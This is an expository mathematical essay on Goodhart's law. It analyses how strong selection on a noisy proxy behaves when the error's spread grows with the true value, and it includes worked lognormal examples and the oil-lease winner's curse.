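# Proxy error that grows with the true value: what strong selection then yields

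## Proxy, true value, error, and the results for constant noise

A proxy is a measurement people use to choose among candidates when they can't observe the quantity they care about. For example, a foundation that wants to fund the research proposals that will do the most good has only reviewers' marks to go by. Goodhart's law is the adage that proxies become less reliable once people start choosing by them. It takes its name from a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, and its usual wording from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

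Several mechanisms can produce that result, and the simplest involves no cheating. Every measurement contains some error, and the candidates with the highest scores tend to be those whose errors raised their scores. Picking the top scorers therefore means picking partly for merit and partly for luck. Probability theory gives fairly precise answers about how that balance shifts as selection gets stricter, provided the errors are independent of merit. There are far fewer results for errors that grow with the quantity measured. For example, a cost estimate that is off by 10 per cent misses by a hundred dollars on a garden shed and by millions on a bridge.

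A candidate has true value V and proxy score U = V + X, where X is the error. Selection at threshold t keeps the candidates with U ≥ t. Raising t increases the selection pressure, meaning that a smaller fraction survives. We compare the mean true value among the survivors, E[V | U ≥ t], with the baseline E[V], which is what picking at random would yield on average.

### Light and heavy tails

What happens at high thresholds depends on the tail of the error, the chance P(X > x) for large x. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, take the exponential distribution as the dividing line. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than that of every exponential distribution, however slow, and light-tailed otherwise. They also warn that different fields use these words differently, so here are the four terms with an example each:

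- Light tail: the normal distribution, which exceeds its mean by ten standard deviations about once in 10²³ draws. The exponential distribution itself also counts as light.
- Heavy tail: the lognormal distribution, which is what you get by exponentiating a normal variable.
- Power-law tail with index α: P(X > x) falls roughly as x to the power −α. With index 2 and a minimum of 1, a draw exceeds 10 once in a hundred times, and doubling x divides the chance by four.
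- Subexponential tail: for two independent draws, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2. Lognormal and power-law errors both qualify.

The last class is called subexponential because its tails fall more slowly than any exponential, as Goldie and Klüppelberg explain in *Subexponential Distributions*. Some statisticians use the same word for nearly the opposite, tails that fall at least exponentially fast. The ratio of 2 reflects the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds a large x, which is about twice the chance for a single draw. If the sum exceeds x no more often than that, then a large sum almost always contains one term that is large by itself. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013) call this the principle of a single big jump in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*.

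Two independent draws from a distribution whose tail is exp(−x^a) illustrate the difference between light and heavy tails. Suppose the draws add up to 25. If a = 2, a light tail, each draw probably contributed about half. If a = 1, the exponential case, every split is equally likely. If a = 0.5, a heavy tail, one draw probably contributed nearly everything. The results about selection depend on the same difference because a score is also a sum of two terms, V and X.

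### The two theorems for independent error

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proved one theorem for each kind of tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, restated both in a paper on training language models against imperfect reward scores. Both theorems require X to be independent of V, so every candidate's error comes from the same distribution, whatever the candidate's true value.

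The light-tail theorem assumes that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, which makes the tail lighter than every exponential. If V has a finite mean and no upper bound, E[V | U ≥ t] then grows without limit, because large errors are so rare that a very high score usually requires a high true value too. For a standard normal error, exceeding 6 is about 290 times rarer than exceeding 5, and exceeding 11 is about 40,000 times rarer than exceeding 10. For any level c, a candidate with V below c needs an error above t − c to pass, while one with V above c + 1 can pass with an error a full unit smaller. As t rises, the larger error becomes ever rarer relative to the smaller one, so the share of survivors with V below c goes to zero. This holds for every c, so the mean goes to infinity.

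If V and X are both normal with mean zero and equal variance, a candidate with score u has an expected true value of u/2. If the error variance is four times as large, the expected true value is u/5. The score is then a much less accurate guide to true value, but a higher score still means a better candidate on average, no matter how high the score is.

In the heavy-tail theorem, V again has a finite mean, X is subexponential, and the tail of V must be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t, meaning that tᵖ·P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1. Then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V] as t grows. A very high score most likely comes from one very large error, and V then makes little difference to whether the score passes the threshold. With a power-law error of index 2, a candidate with V = 3 has only about a 6 per cent better chance of passing a threshold of 100 than one with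 V = 0, and at a threshold of 1,000 the advantage is 0.6 per cent. The effect of V on selection therefore vanishes over the whole range where nearly all candidates lie. The rest of the proof deals with the other ways of reaching the threshold. Subexponentiality makes it unlikely that V and X are both moderately large, and the lighter tail of V makes it unlikely that V reaches the threshold alone.

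A calculation with standard tools, which is in neither paper, shows why the condition p > 1 is needed. In this example, the error X has a power-law tail of index 2 and the true value V has one of index 2.5. At a high threshold t, nearly all survivors passed because of a large error, since V > t is rarer than X > t by a factor of √t. But the few that passed because of a high true value have V above t, so they contribute a term of order t/√t = √t to the mean. The mean therefore grows without limit as t rises, even though the typical survivor is no better than a random candidate. The mean returns to the baseline only if the two indices differ by more than one.

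The theorems do not cover exponential error. The chance that such an error exceeds t + 1 is always the same fraction of the chance that it exceeds t, so an extra unit of V multiplies the chance of passing a threshold of 100 by the same factor as for a threshold of 10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that for V uniform between 0 and 1, the selected mean then rises to a fixed level and stays there. The table below shows E[V | U ≥ t] for the same uniform V, with a baseline of 0.50, under exponential, normal (light-tailed) and power-law (heavy-tailed) error. The normal and power-law figures come from direct integration, not from a published table.

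| Threshold t | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Exponential error, mean 1 | Power-law error, index 2, minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

(The exponential and power-law errors have positive means. That is harmless, since adding a constant to every score only moves the threshold.)

The power-law column peaks at t = 2 and then declines, so moderate selection helped and further selection lost the gain. At t = 10, about one candidate in 90 passes with the power-law error, compared with about one in 10²⁰ with the normal error. Nobody will ever select that hard, so a true limit theorem can describe thresholds that nobody reaches in practice.

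Exponential error can produce a plateau even when V has no upper bound. If V is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, selection at a high threshold multiplies the density of V by eᵛ, which shifts the mean of the normal distribution from 0 to 1. The mean of V among the selected items therefore levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

### What "catastrophic" means, and four outcomes

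Kwa and colleagues call the return to the baseline "catastrophic Goodhart". The name, which echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network losing an old skill while learning a new one, overstates the result. It means that selection achieves nothing on average, not that it does damage. With independent error, selection can't lower the mean true value, as Thomas and Kwa show in a short proof. Among candidates with error x, the survivors are exactly those with V ≥ t − x, and cutting off the low end of a distribution never lowers its mean. This holds for every x, so it holds on average over x. The proof fails if the distribution of V depends on the error, and dependent errors can push the selected mean below the baseline, even when they average zero at every true value.

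As the threshold rises, then, the selected mean can do one of four things:

- Gain without limit: it grows forever or, if V has a maximum, approaches that maximum.
- Gain that levels off: it settles somewhere above the baseline but short of the maximum.
- Return to the baseline: any early gain disappears.
- Fall below the baseline: picking at random would have been better.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies the same outcomes differently. Its "no Goodhart" and "benign" cases both involve gains without limit, and differ only in whether the score stays correlated with the true value among the survivors. "Weak" means that the selected mean stays bounded below its maximum, which covers levelling off, a return to the baseline and a moderate fall below it. "Strong" means that the mean sinks to the lowest value possible, the worst version of falling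 below the baseline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "weak" and "strong" for a correlation among the survivors that is near zero or negative, respectively. The four descriptive names are less catchy, but they separate outcomes that a selector would want to distinguish.

### Errors whose spread depends on the true value

Independence is a much stronger condition than it sounds. It rules out errors that lean high or low for some true values, and it also rules out errors that never lean either way but are wider for some true values than for others. The simplest model of such an error is

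X = σ(V)·Z,

where Z is noise independent of V, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the positive function σ sets the spread of the error at each true value. A constant σ brings back the independent case. With σ(V) = 0.1·V, the typical error is a tenth of the true value. Statisticians call errors of varying spread heteroscedastic.

A closely related case is multiplicative error, where U = V·W, V is positive, and W is a positive multiplier independent of V. The error is then X = V(W − 1), and its spread is proportional to V. If W averages 1, the score is right on average at every true value.

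The usual checks on a measurement, for bias and for correlation between the error and the true value, don't detect this kind of dependence. In the first model the mean error at any true value v is σ(v)·E[Z] = 0, so the score is unbiased. The covariance of V and X is E[V·σ(V)]·E[Z], which is also zero, so they are uncorrelated. But the variance of the error at v is σ(v)², which changes with v. Suppose half the candidates are worth 10 and half are worth 100, and every score is 10 per cent too high or too low with equal chance. The errors are ±1 for the first half and ±10 for the second. They average zero in both halves and are uncorrelated with V, but an error of 10 occurs only when the candidate is worth 100. Models in which V and X are jointly normal, such as one of the two that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, can't represent dependence without correlation, because jointly normal variables with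 zero correlation are independent.

Varying spread can also give the errors a misleading tail. Foss and colleagues note that the product of two independent exponential variables is heavy-tailed, though each factor is light-tailed. For example, let V and W be independent exponential variables with mean 1. The error V(W − 1) exceeds 90 whenever V and W both exceed 10, which happens about twice in a billion draws, whereas a single exponential variable exceeds 90 less than once in 10³⁹. Someone who plotted these errors without looking at V would see a heavy tail and use the heavy-tail theorem to predict a return to the baseline. The theorem does not support that prediction, because the errors are not independent of V.

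The importance of spread came up early in the online discussion of Goodhart's law. Replying to Scott Garrabrant's question *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, John Maxwell wrote that if a proxy consists of the thing you want plus "unrelated noise that's roughly constant in magnitude", you should maximise it as hard as you can, because the highest score will tend to be a point where the noise and the true value are both high. He added that the constant-magnitude condition is important, because a machine-learning model's errors are probably larger on inputs unlike its training data, and the top scorers might then be inputs chosen mainly for their noise. *Constructing Goodhart* repeats his remark without that caveat to support the claim that there is no Goodhart effect without much more substantive assumptions. The heavy-tail theorem shows that this claim is too strong even for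 independent noise, because an error can have the same distribution for every candidate and still dominate the selection.

Maxwell's condition therefore has to cover both the tail of the noise and its spread. The two theorems deal with the tail but don't cover noise whose spread varies. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems to fail in practice, and report that the intuitively obvious ways of relaxing it make the theorems false. If the spread rises with V, intuition doesn't settle what strong selection yields. High scores need large errors, so strong selection might mostly select for noise, much as it does with heavy tails. Or the large errors might occur mostly on valuable candidates, in which case selecting for noise would find those candidates too.

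## How strong selection favours values with wide errors

Bayes' rule decides between these two possibilities. Take all the candidates with the same true value v. One of them passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v, so its chance of passing is

h(v) = P(X ≥ t − v given V = v).

Among the survivors, the weight of each value v is its original frequency times h(v). The selected mean is the average of V under these new weights:

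E[V | U ≥ t] = E[V·h(V)] / E[h(V)].

For example, suppose half the candidates are worth 0 and pass 1 per cent of the time, and the other half are worth 1 and pass 3 per cent of the time. Three quarters of the survivors are then worth 1, so their mean value is 0.75.

Kwa and colleagues use a ratio of this kind to prove their heavy-tail theorem. They assume that the error is independent of V, so a higher true value raises a candidate's chance of passing only because the candidate needs a smaller error. When the error depends on V, the true value also affects how common errors of a given size are.

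Raising the threshold t changes only h, not the original frequencies. Every h(v) shrinks as t rises, but some shrink much faster than others, and the values whose chances shrink most slowly come to dominate the survivors. An advantage of one or two units in true value is small compared with the error needed to pass a high threshold, so the thickness of the error's tail usually matters more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say informally that, under over-optimisation, the true value will take "values that maximize the thickness of the tail distribution" of the error. This is their intuition for a constructed example in which the selected mean falls without limit, but the same mechanism can also favour good candidates.

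Only the upper tail of a group's errors helps it pass. If its scores are often far too low and never too high, its errors are wide but don't help.

### Two groups with normal noise

Suppose half the candidates are worth 0 and half are worth 1, and the errors are normal with mean zero. The mean value is 0.5 before selection, and afterwards it equals the share of selected candidates that are worth 1. If the errors at value v have standard deviation σ(v), a candidate of that value passes the threshold t with probability P(Z ≥ (t − v)/σ(v)), where Z is standard normal. The figures below are calculated from this formula, not taken from a paper.

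| Spread at V = 0 and at V = 1 | Threshold t | Chance of passing, V = 0 | Chance of passing, V = 1 | Good group's share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (rising) | 1 | 0.159 | 0.500 | 75.9% |
| | 3 | 0.00135 | 0.159 | 99.2% |
| | 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0062 | over 99.99% |
| 1 and 1 (constant) | 1 | 0.159 | 0.500 | 75.9% |
| | 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0228 | 94.4% |
| | 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.7% |
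| 2 and 1 (falling) | 1 | 0.309 | 0.500 | 61.8% |
| | 3 | 0.0668 | 0.0228 | 25.4% |
| | 6 | 0.00135 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02% |

Doubling the spread of the good group's errors makes its scores less accurate, but at t = 3 it raises the group's share of the survivors from 94.4 to 99.2 per cent. A good candidate then needs an error of only one standard deviation to pass, instead of two. Doubling the spread of the worthless group's errors instead lowers the good group's share, and by t = 6 almost none of the survivors are good.

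In the falling case, selection helps before it hurts. The good group's share starts at 50 per cent, peaks at about 63 per cent near t = 0.4, and is back at 50 per cent at t = 2, where candidates in both groups need an error of exactly one standard deviation. After that it collapses. The reason is that a normal tail shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2), where z is the required error in standard deviations. Leaving out slowly varying factors, the odds that a survivor is good are then about

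exp(t − 3t²/8 − 1/2).

The term t comes from the good group's head start, and the term 3t²/8 is the penalty for its narrower errors. The head start matters more at low thresholds, but the penalty grows with the square of t and eventually outweighs it. In the rising case the corresponding exponent is 3t²/8 + t/4 − 1/8, so the head start and the wider errors both favour the good group.

These effects can occur without extreme selection. In the falling case, t = 2 keeps the top 16 per cent of candidates and t = 3 keeps the top 4.5 per cent. A grant panel could easily be that strict. A panel that first tested its scores by keeping the top 40 per cent (t = 1) would find that they worked. If it then tightened the cut to 4.5 per cent, it would end up with a worse set of proposals than a lottery would have given it.

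The contrast is even larger when each case keeps the same fraction of candidates. This comparison is slightly fairer than using one threshold, because wider errors let more candidates past a threshold. Among the top 1.2 per cent of candidates, good ones make up over 99.99 per cent when the spread of the errors rises with the true value, 94.4 per cent when it is constant and 5.6 per cent when it falls.

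A group with wide errors can come to dominate the survivors even if it starts out very small. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is worthless, with an error of spread 2, and the rest are worth 1, with errors of spread 1. At t = 6 the worthless candidates make up 82 per cent of the survivors, though by then fewer than two candidates in a million pass. The wider group's advantage grows without limit as t rises because the errors have normal tails; with power-law tails, it would settle at a fixed factor.

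Candidates with middling true values can have the widest errors. For example, three equally common true values of 0, 1 and 2 could have error spreads of 1, 2 and 1. The mean true value of the selected candidates then rises from its baseline of 1 to about 1.57 near t = 2, but falls back to 1.01 by t = 6, because nearly all the survivors by then come from the middle group. This happens without any heavy-tailed errors. The light-tail theorem rules out such a return to the baseline only when true values have no upper bound and errors are independent of them.

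### Why multiplicative error can't push the mean below the baseline

With multiplicative error, U = V·W, the chance of passing a positive threshold t is

h(v) = P(W ≥ t/v).

A larger v lowers the multiplier a candidate needs, so h(v) never decreases as v rises. The selected mean is therefore at least the baseline at every threshold, whatever the distribution of W.

The proof uses an inequality about increasing functions that the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Chebyshev inequality* dates to 1882. This is different from the better-known Chebyshev inequality, which limits how often a variable is far from its mean. *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality* (Jakubowski, 2020) gives the version needed for selection: if two functions never decrease, their values at the same random variable have a covariance of at least zero. Here, the two functions are v itself and h(v).

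To see why it holds, draw two candidates independently, with true values V and V′, and consider the product

(V − V′)·(h(V) − h(V′)).

The candidate with the higher true value has at least as good a chance of passing, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and the product is never negative. Its expected value, 2·(E[V·h(V)] − E[V]·E[h(V)]), therefore can't be negative. Dividing by E[h(V)], the overall chance of passing, gives E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V]. This is a standard inequality applied to selection, not a published theorem about Goodhart's law. V must have a finite mean, but W can have a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite.

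The same argument works for the share of candidates worth at least c, whatever c is. We replace v with a function that is 1 if v ≥ c and 0 otherwise. This function also never decreases as v increases, so that share is no lower among the survivors than it was before selection.

Jakubowski also proved that the covariance is zero only if one of the two functions is constant over the values that occur. The selected mean therefore exceeds the baseline unless all candidates are worth the same or all have the same chance of passing. Candidates can have the same chance of passing even when their values differ. Suppose half are worth 1 and half are worth 2, and the multiplier is 1,000 for 1 per cent of each group and 1 for the rest. At t = 2, every candidate worth 2 passes but only 1 per cent of the others do, so the selected mean is 1.99. At t = 10, exactly the candidates with the large multiplier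 pass, so the mean returns to the baseline of 1.5. At t = 1,500, only candidates that are worth 2 and have the large multiplier pass, so the mean is 2. Stricter selection therefore isn't always better than milder selection, although the mean never falls below the baseline.

The proof works for any score, multiplicative or not, that gives better candidates at least as good a chance of passing at every threshold. Statisticians call this property positive regression dependence. *Some Concepts of Dependence* (Lehmann, 1966) includes it among three successively stronger definitions of positive dependence.

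### The qualification for V + σ(V)·Z

The additive model doesn't always have that property, even if the spread σ never falls as V rises. When a candidate's V is below the threshold t, a higher true value raises its chance of passing by reducing the shortfall t − v, and a wider spread raises it further by making an error large enough to cover the shortfall more likely. But a candidate with V already above t fails only if it has a large enough negative error, and a wider spread makes such errors more common.

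The two groups with rising spread show the effect at t = −2, a low threshold that 95.5 per cent of candidates pass. About three quarters of the rejected candidates are good, because the good group has wider errors in both directions. Good candidates therefore make up 48.8 per cent of the survivors, down from 50 per cent before selection.

Multiplicative error avoids this problem because the margin above a positive threshold, measured in units of spread, increases with v. If σ(v) = k·v, that margin is (v − t)/(k·v). More generally, if true values and the threshold are positive, h(v) never decreases when the spread rises with v but no faster than in proportion to it.

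If the spread rises faster than that, the result still holds at every threshold t at or above the baseline mean m = E[V]. A candidate worth less than m needs a larger standardised error to pass than one worth exactly m, because it has further to go and its spread is no wider. A candidate worth more than m needs a smaller one, and if it is already above t it needs no positive error. So the chance of passing, h(v), is at most h(m) when v is below m and at least h(m) when v is above m. The product (V − m)·(h(V) − h(m)) is then never negative, and taking its expected value gives E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ m. This too is standard probability and not a published theorem. It assumes only that Z is independent of V, that σ never falls as V rises, and that V has a finite mean. Strong selection normally uses thresholds far above m, so the exception for thresholds below m matters mainly when weeding out a few of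 the worst candidates.

### Better choices, worse estimates

That the mean doesn't fall below the baseline is only part of what a selector wants to know. It also matters how fast the mean rises as selection gets stricter, and by how much the scores overstate it. For jointly normal V and X with mean zero, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that at high thresholds the selected mean is approximately

t·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

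where a is the variance of V, b (smaller than a) is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a = 4 and b = 1, the selected mean is about 0.8·t if c = 0, 0.71·t if c = 1, and t if c = −1. It grows without limit in all three cases, but at different rates. The survivors' scores are themselves close to t, so the scores overstate the true values by about 20 per cent of t, 29 per cent of t and almost nothing, respectively. If c is below −1, the scores even understate them.

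In that model, the scores overstate the true values less whenever the mean rises faster. This relationship does not always hold when the spread varies. In the two-group example at t = 3, constant spread gives survivors a mean true value of 0.94 and a mean score of 3.37, an overstatement of 2.42. Rising spread increases the mean true value to 0.99, but it also increases the mean score to 4.04, an overstatement of 3.05. If the rising case keeps the same fraction of candidates as the constant one, the overstatement is about 4.7. The wider errors on good candidates therefore improve the selection of proposals but make the scores less accurate forecasts of what the selected proposals will achieve.

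El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a different quantity, the correlation between score and true value among the survivors. Suppose the error is independent of V and has a power-law tail of index 3. Errors above a large x then average 1.5·x. At a threshold of 10, survivors worth 0 have an average score of 15. Survivors worth 1 needed an error of only 9, so their average score is 14.5. Among the survivors, higher scores therefore tend to indicate slightly worse candidates, even though the survivors as a group are better than the baseline.

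When V has no upper bound, the original frequencies matter again at high thresholds. For every value there is a higher one with wider errors, but candidates with that higher value are rarer. How far the selected mean rises depends on whether the chance of passing grows with v faster than the frequency of v falls.

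## Lognormal error worked through

When the true value and the multiplier are both lognormal, taking logarithms turns the problem into ordinary regression with normal variables, so we can calculate how fast the selected mean rises in this case. The derivation below applies textbook probability to selection and is not a published theorem about Goodhart's law.

Let log V be normal with mean μ and variance s², and let the score be U = V·W, where W is lognormal, independent of V and has mean 1. Write τ² for the variance of log W. The mean of a lognormal variable is the exponential of its log-mean plus half its log-variance, so for W to average 1, log W must have mean −τ²/2. Taking logs of the score gives

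log U = log V + log W,

a sum of two independent normal variables. It has mean μ − τ²/2 and variance s² + τ². The share of that variance that comes from true value is

β = s²/(s² + τ²).

Suppose a candidate has score u. Normal regression attributes a fraction β of the score's deviation from its mean to log V, so log V is normal with

mean μ + β·(log u − μ + τ²/2) and variance (1 − β)·s².

The variance (1 − β)·s² equals βτ², as substituting for β confirms. To get back from logs to values, we add half this variance to the mean and exponentiate. The two terms of βτ²/2 then combine:

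E[V | U = u] = exp((1 − β)μ + βτ²)·u^β.

The expected true value is therefore a power of the score. Since β lies strictly between 0 and 1, the expected true value always rises with the score and has no upper limit, but it rises more slowly than the score.

### The numbers when value and noise are equally spread

With μ = 0 and s = τ = 1, β is 0.5, the baseline is 1.65, and the expected value at score u is 1.65·√u. A candidate needs four times the score to have twice the expected value. The table compares this with perfect selection, which would rank candidates by V itself.

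| Share of candidates kept | Score at the cutoff | Expected true value at that score | True value at the cutoff under perfect selection | Score divided by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 16.3 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 11.4 | 22 | 4.2 |
| One in a million | 504 | 37 | 116 | 13.6 |

These figures describe a candidate exactly at the cutoff. The average over everyone above it is somewhat higher, at 8.7 for the top 1 per cent and 43 for the top one in a million.

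The scores become worse forecasts all the way down the table, but the candidates still get better. A score of 504 is nearly 14 times the candidate's expected value, yet that expected value is still more than 20 times the average. Low scores are too low on average. For example, a candidate with a score of 1 has an expected value of 1.65. The score and the expected value are equal at about 2.7, and about 14 per cent of candidates score higher than that. So although the score is right on average at every true value, it is too low on average for most candidates and too high for the high scorers a selector would pick.

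The formula also shows that a very high score usually combines an extreme true value with an extreme multiplier. A typical candidate with a score of 504 has a true value of about 29, compared with a median of 1, and a multiplier of about 17, compared with a median of 0.61. On the log scale, this is the light-tailed pattern, in which a high total does not come from a single big jump.

### The same error tail without the dependence

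Across all candidates, the errors have a much heavier tail than the true values. The error V(W − 1) exceeds 100 about once in 10,000 draws, while the true value V exceeds 100 only about once in 485,000. The gap widens at higher thresholds because the error's upper tail approaches that of the score, which is lognormal with log-variance 2, while V has log-variance 1. The ratio of V's tail probability to the error's falls faster than any inverse power of the threshold.

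The mean grows without limit, although the heavy-tail theorem in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* would predict a return to the baseline of 1.65 based on these tails alone.

The prediction would be correct if the errors were independent of the true values. Randomly shuffling the errors among the candidates would make them so, without changing the distribution of either the errors or the true values. The heavy-tail theorem would then apply, and a very high score would usually belong to an ordinary candidate who happened to receive a large positive error.

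The next table gives the mean true value of everyone who scores above a threshold. The middle column uses the multiplicative model. The right-hand column, computed by numerical integration, uses the score V + X, where X is independent of V and lognormal with log-mean −0.5 and log-variance 2. The tail of the multiplicative error approaches the tail of this lognormal distribution.

| Threshold | Mean true value, multiplicative error | Mean true value, independent additive error |
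|---|---|---|
| 16.3 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 504 | 43 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 130 | 1.65 |

At the lowest threshold, 16.3, the two kinds of error give fairly similar means, because many candidates still pass largely on merit under either. Part of the difference there arises because 1.6 per cent of candidates pass under independent error and 1 per cent under multiplicative error. A selector who only ever keeps the top one or two per cent could go for years without noticing which kind of error applied. From a threshold of 100 upwards, the shares that pass are nearly the same. By 504, nearly all the gain has disappeared under independent error, while the mean under multiplicative error is about 26 times the baseline.

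The columns differ in which candidates get the large errors. In the multiplicative model, half the candidates whose error exceeds 100 have a true value above 13, compared with a median of 1 for all candidates. To have an error of 100, a candidate worth 1 needs a multiplier of 101, while a candidate worth 20 needs a multiplier of only 6. Selecting for large errors therefore also selects for large values. After the shuffle, the size of a candidate's error is unrelated to its true value. The histogram of errors is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing errors with true values, which must be known for at least some past candidates.

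### A noisier multiplier

Expected value keeps rising with the score even when the noise is large, but it rises slowly. With τ = 2, the log-variance of the multiplier is four times that of the true value, and β falls to 0.2. The expected value at score u is then 2.23·u^0.2, so multiplying the score by 32 only doubles the expected value.

At the top-1-per-cent cutoff, the score is about 25 and the expected true value is 4.2. At the one-in-a-million cutoff, the score is about 5,600 and the expected true value is 12.5, so the score overstates the value nearly 450-fold. Such a score is close to useless as a forecast, but selecting on it still yields candidates with an expected value several times the baseline, and stricter selection raises that value further.

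It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of how strict the selection is. If the cutoff lies z standard deviations above the mean on the log scale, the expected true value there is

exp(μ + s·√β·z + (1 − β)·s²/2),

compared with exp(μ + s·z) under perfect selection. Apart from a constant factor, noise has the same effect as shrinking the log-spread of the true values from s to s·√β. With s = 1 that is a reduction to 0.71 when τ = 1 and to 0.45 when τ = 2. No finite amount of noise reduces it to zero, so the expected value never stops growing.

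However, the share of the possible gain that a selector captures goes to zero as the cutoff becomes stricter. With τ = 1, the expected value is 65 per cent of what perfect selection achieves at a cutoff of 1 per cent, and 32 per cent at a cutoff of one in a million. With τ = 2, the shares are 41 and 11 per cent. Better measurement, where feasible, is therefore worth most to selectors who use the strictest cutoffs.

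### Mean 1 or median 1

A lognormal multiplier with mean 1 is usually below 1, and rare large overestimates balance the many underestimates. With τ = 1, the median multiplier is 0.61 and 69 per cent of candidates have scores below their true value. With τ = 2, the median is 0.14 and 84 per cent of candidates score below their true value.

Some authors set the median to 1 instead, so that overestimates and underestimates are equally common. Engelbrecht-Wiggans (1979), in *Bidding in Auctions with Multiplicative Lognormal Errors*, does this by giving the log-error a mean of zero. The multiplier then has a mean of exp(τ²/2), which is 1.65 for τ = 1 and 7.4 for τ = 2, and the formula becomes

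E[V | U = u] = exp((1 − β)μ + βτ²/2)·u^β.

Switching the error from mean 1 to median 1 multiplies every score by the same constant, so selection picks the same candidates. The switch does matter to anyone who reads the scores as forecasts. With s = τ = 1, the score at the 1 per cent cutoff rises from 16.3 to 26.8 while the expected true value stays at 6.7, so the overstatement is fourfold instead of 2.4-fold. Mean 1 makes scores accurate on average, whereas median 1 makes them too high as often as too low, and with τ = 2 the two sets of scores differ by a factor of about seven.

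### Oil leases and the winner's curse

Oil companies were using lognormal estimates for selection decades before the discussion of Goodhart's law reached this question. When the US government auctioned drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, each company estimated what a tract was worth and submitted a sealed bid. Ed Capen, a researcher at Atlantic Refining, recalled in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* that the company won virtually everything it bid on at one sale, which left it short of money for a couple of years. Before the next sale, the geologists lowered their estimates of success, the geophysicists shrank the targets, and a colleague, Bill Campbell, had already cut the bids by about 30 per cent. Because of these combined cuts, the company bought nothing at that sale.

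Campbell and Bob Clapp then built a simulation of the bidding with 20,000 random trials. The team chose the lognormal distribution because they had seen it in actual bids and expected it from theory. An estimate of a tract's worth is the product of several uncertain factors, so its logarithm is a sum, which tends towards a normal distribution. Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their analysis in 1971 as "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations". Randall (1990), in *How to Estimate Worth of Minor Value Oil, Gas Producing Properties*, notes that their published formula used an exponential distribution instead, because they couldn't do the integrals with the lognormal.

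They concluded that the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the tract's value. A company's estimates can therefore be right on average over all the tracts it bids on but too high on the ones it wins. The paper named this effect the winner's curse, and Thaler (1988) credits them with discussing it first. *On Competitive Bidding* later examined their hypothesis with a formal model and found that it holds much more generally than for oil leases.

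Their remedy was to bid well below the estimate. According to AAPG Explorer, the bid was about 30 per cent of the estimate, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. Capen recalled that this strategy saved the company about $300 million at one sale, though he was judging his own method.

The spread of real bids suggests why the discount had to be so large. *Federal Onshore Oil and Gas Lease Bonus Bids, 1972-1977* (Lohrenz and Pederson, 1979), written for the US Geological Survey, studied 5,409 bids on onshore leases. The logs of competing bids on the same lease had a pooled standard deviation of 1.156, and earlier work had found 1.037 offshore. Bids reflect strategy as well as estimates, so these aren't pure measures of error, but they are close to the τ = 1 of the worked example. If the error multipliers have a median of 1 and their logs have a standard deviation of 1, the highest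 of four estimates is typically 2.8 times the true value, and the highest of eight is 4.2 times. (I calculated these figures from the expected maximum of normal draws; they are not from the 1971 paper.) Bidding 30 per cent of the estimate would therefore typically leave the winner a margin against three similar rivals, but against seven the winner would still pay too much.

The lognormal fit the bids less closely than its popularity implied. Lohrenz and Pederson could rarely reject it, but they warned that their test was weak. On leases with many bidders, the highest bids were lower than a lognormal distribution predicts. This has little effect on picking the best of a handful of bids, but it would greatly affect the one-in-a-million figures above, which depend on the lognormal shape holding far out in the tail.

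Large gaps between bids have persisted. Walls reports in *Winner's curse* that in Gulf sales since 2010 with two or more bidders, the winning bid averaged slightly more than double the next one. The gap measures how much the bidders disagreed, but doesn't by itself show that the winners lost money.

The winner's curse is consistent with the finding that selection still works under multiplicative error, because the two concern different choices. Rival bids on one tract are all based on estimates of the same true value, so the highest bid can differ from the others only because of its estimation error or how aggressively the company bids. When a company ranks different tracts by its own estimates, the true values differ too, and the power formula applies.

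Engelbrecht-Wiggans combined the two in an example based on a federal offshore sale, with a log-variance of 4 for the tracts' values and 1 for the errors. That makes β = 0.8, so a tract with double the estimate has only about 1.74 times the expected value. A bidder who always offers a fixed fraction of the estimate discounts the highest estimates no more than the others. Against seven rivals who bid that way, a bidder who switched to a fixed multiple of the estimate raised to the power 0.8 increased their expected profit from about $2.8 million to about $4.1 million.

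## Light-tailed errors whose spread rises with value

In the lognormal example, both the true value and the multiplier have heavy tails, so the errors do too. But a product can have a heavy tail even when neither factor has one, as with the earlier pair of exponential variables. To see what strong selection yields in that case, we can find the most likely way for a candidate to reach a high score.

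### How the tails of two factors combine

Suppose V and W are positive and independent, with tails

P(V > v) = exp(−v^a) and P(W > w) = exp(−w^b).

A larger exponent means a lighter tail, and an exponent below 1 means the tail is heavy. The exponential distribution has exponent 1, and a normal distribution has exponent 2 if we ignore constants and slowly varying factors.

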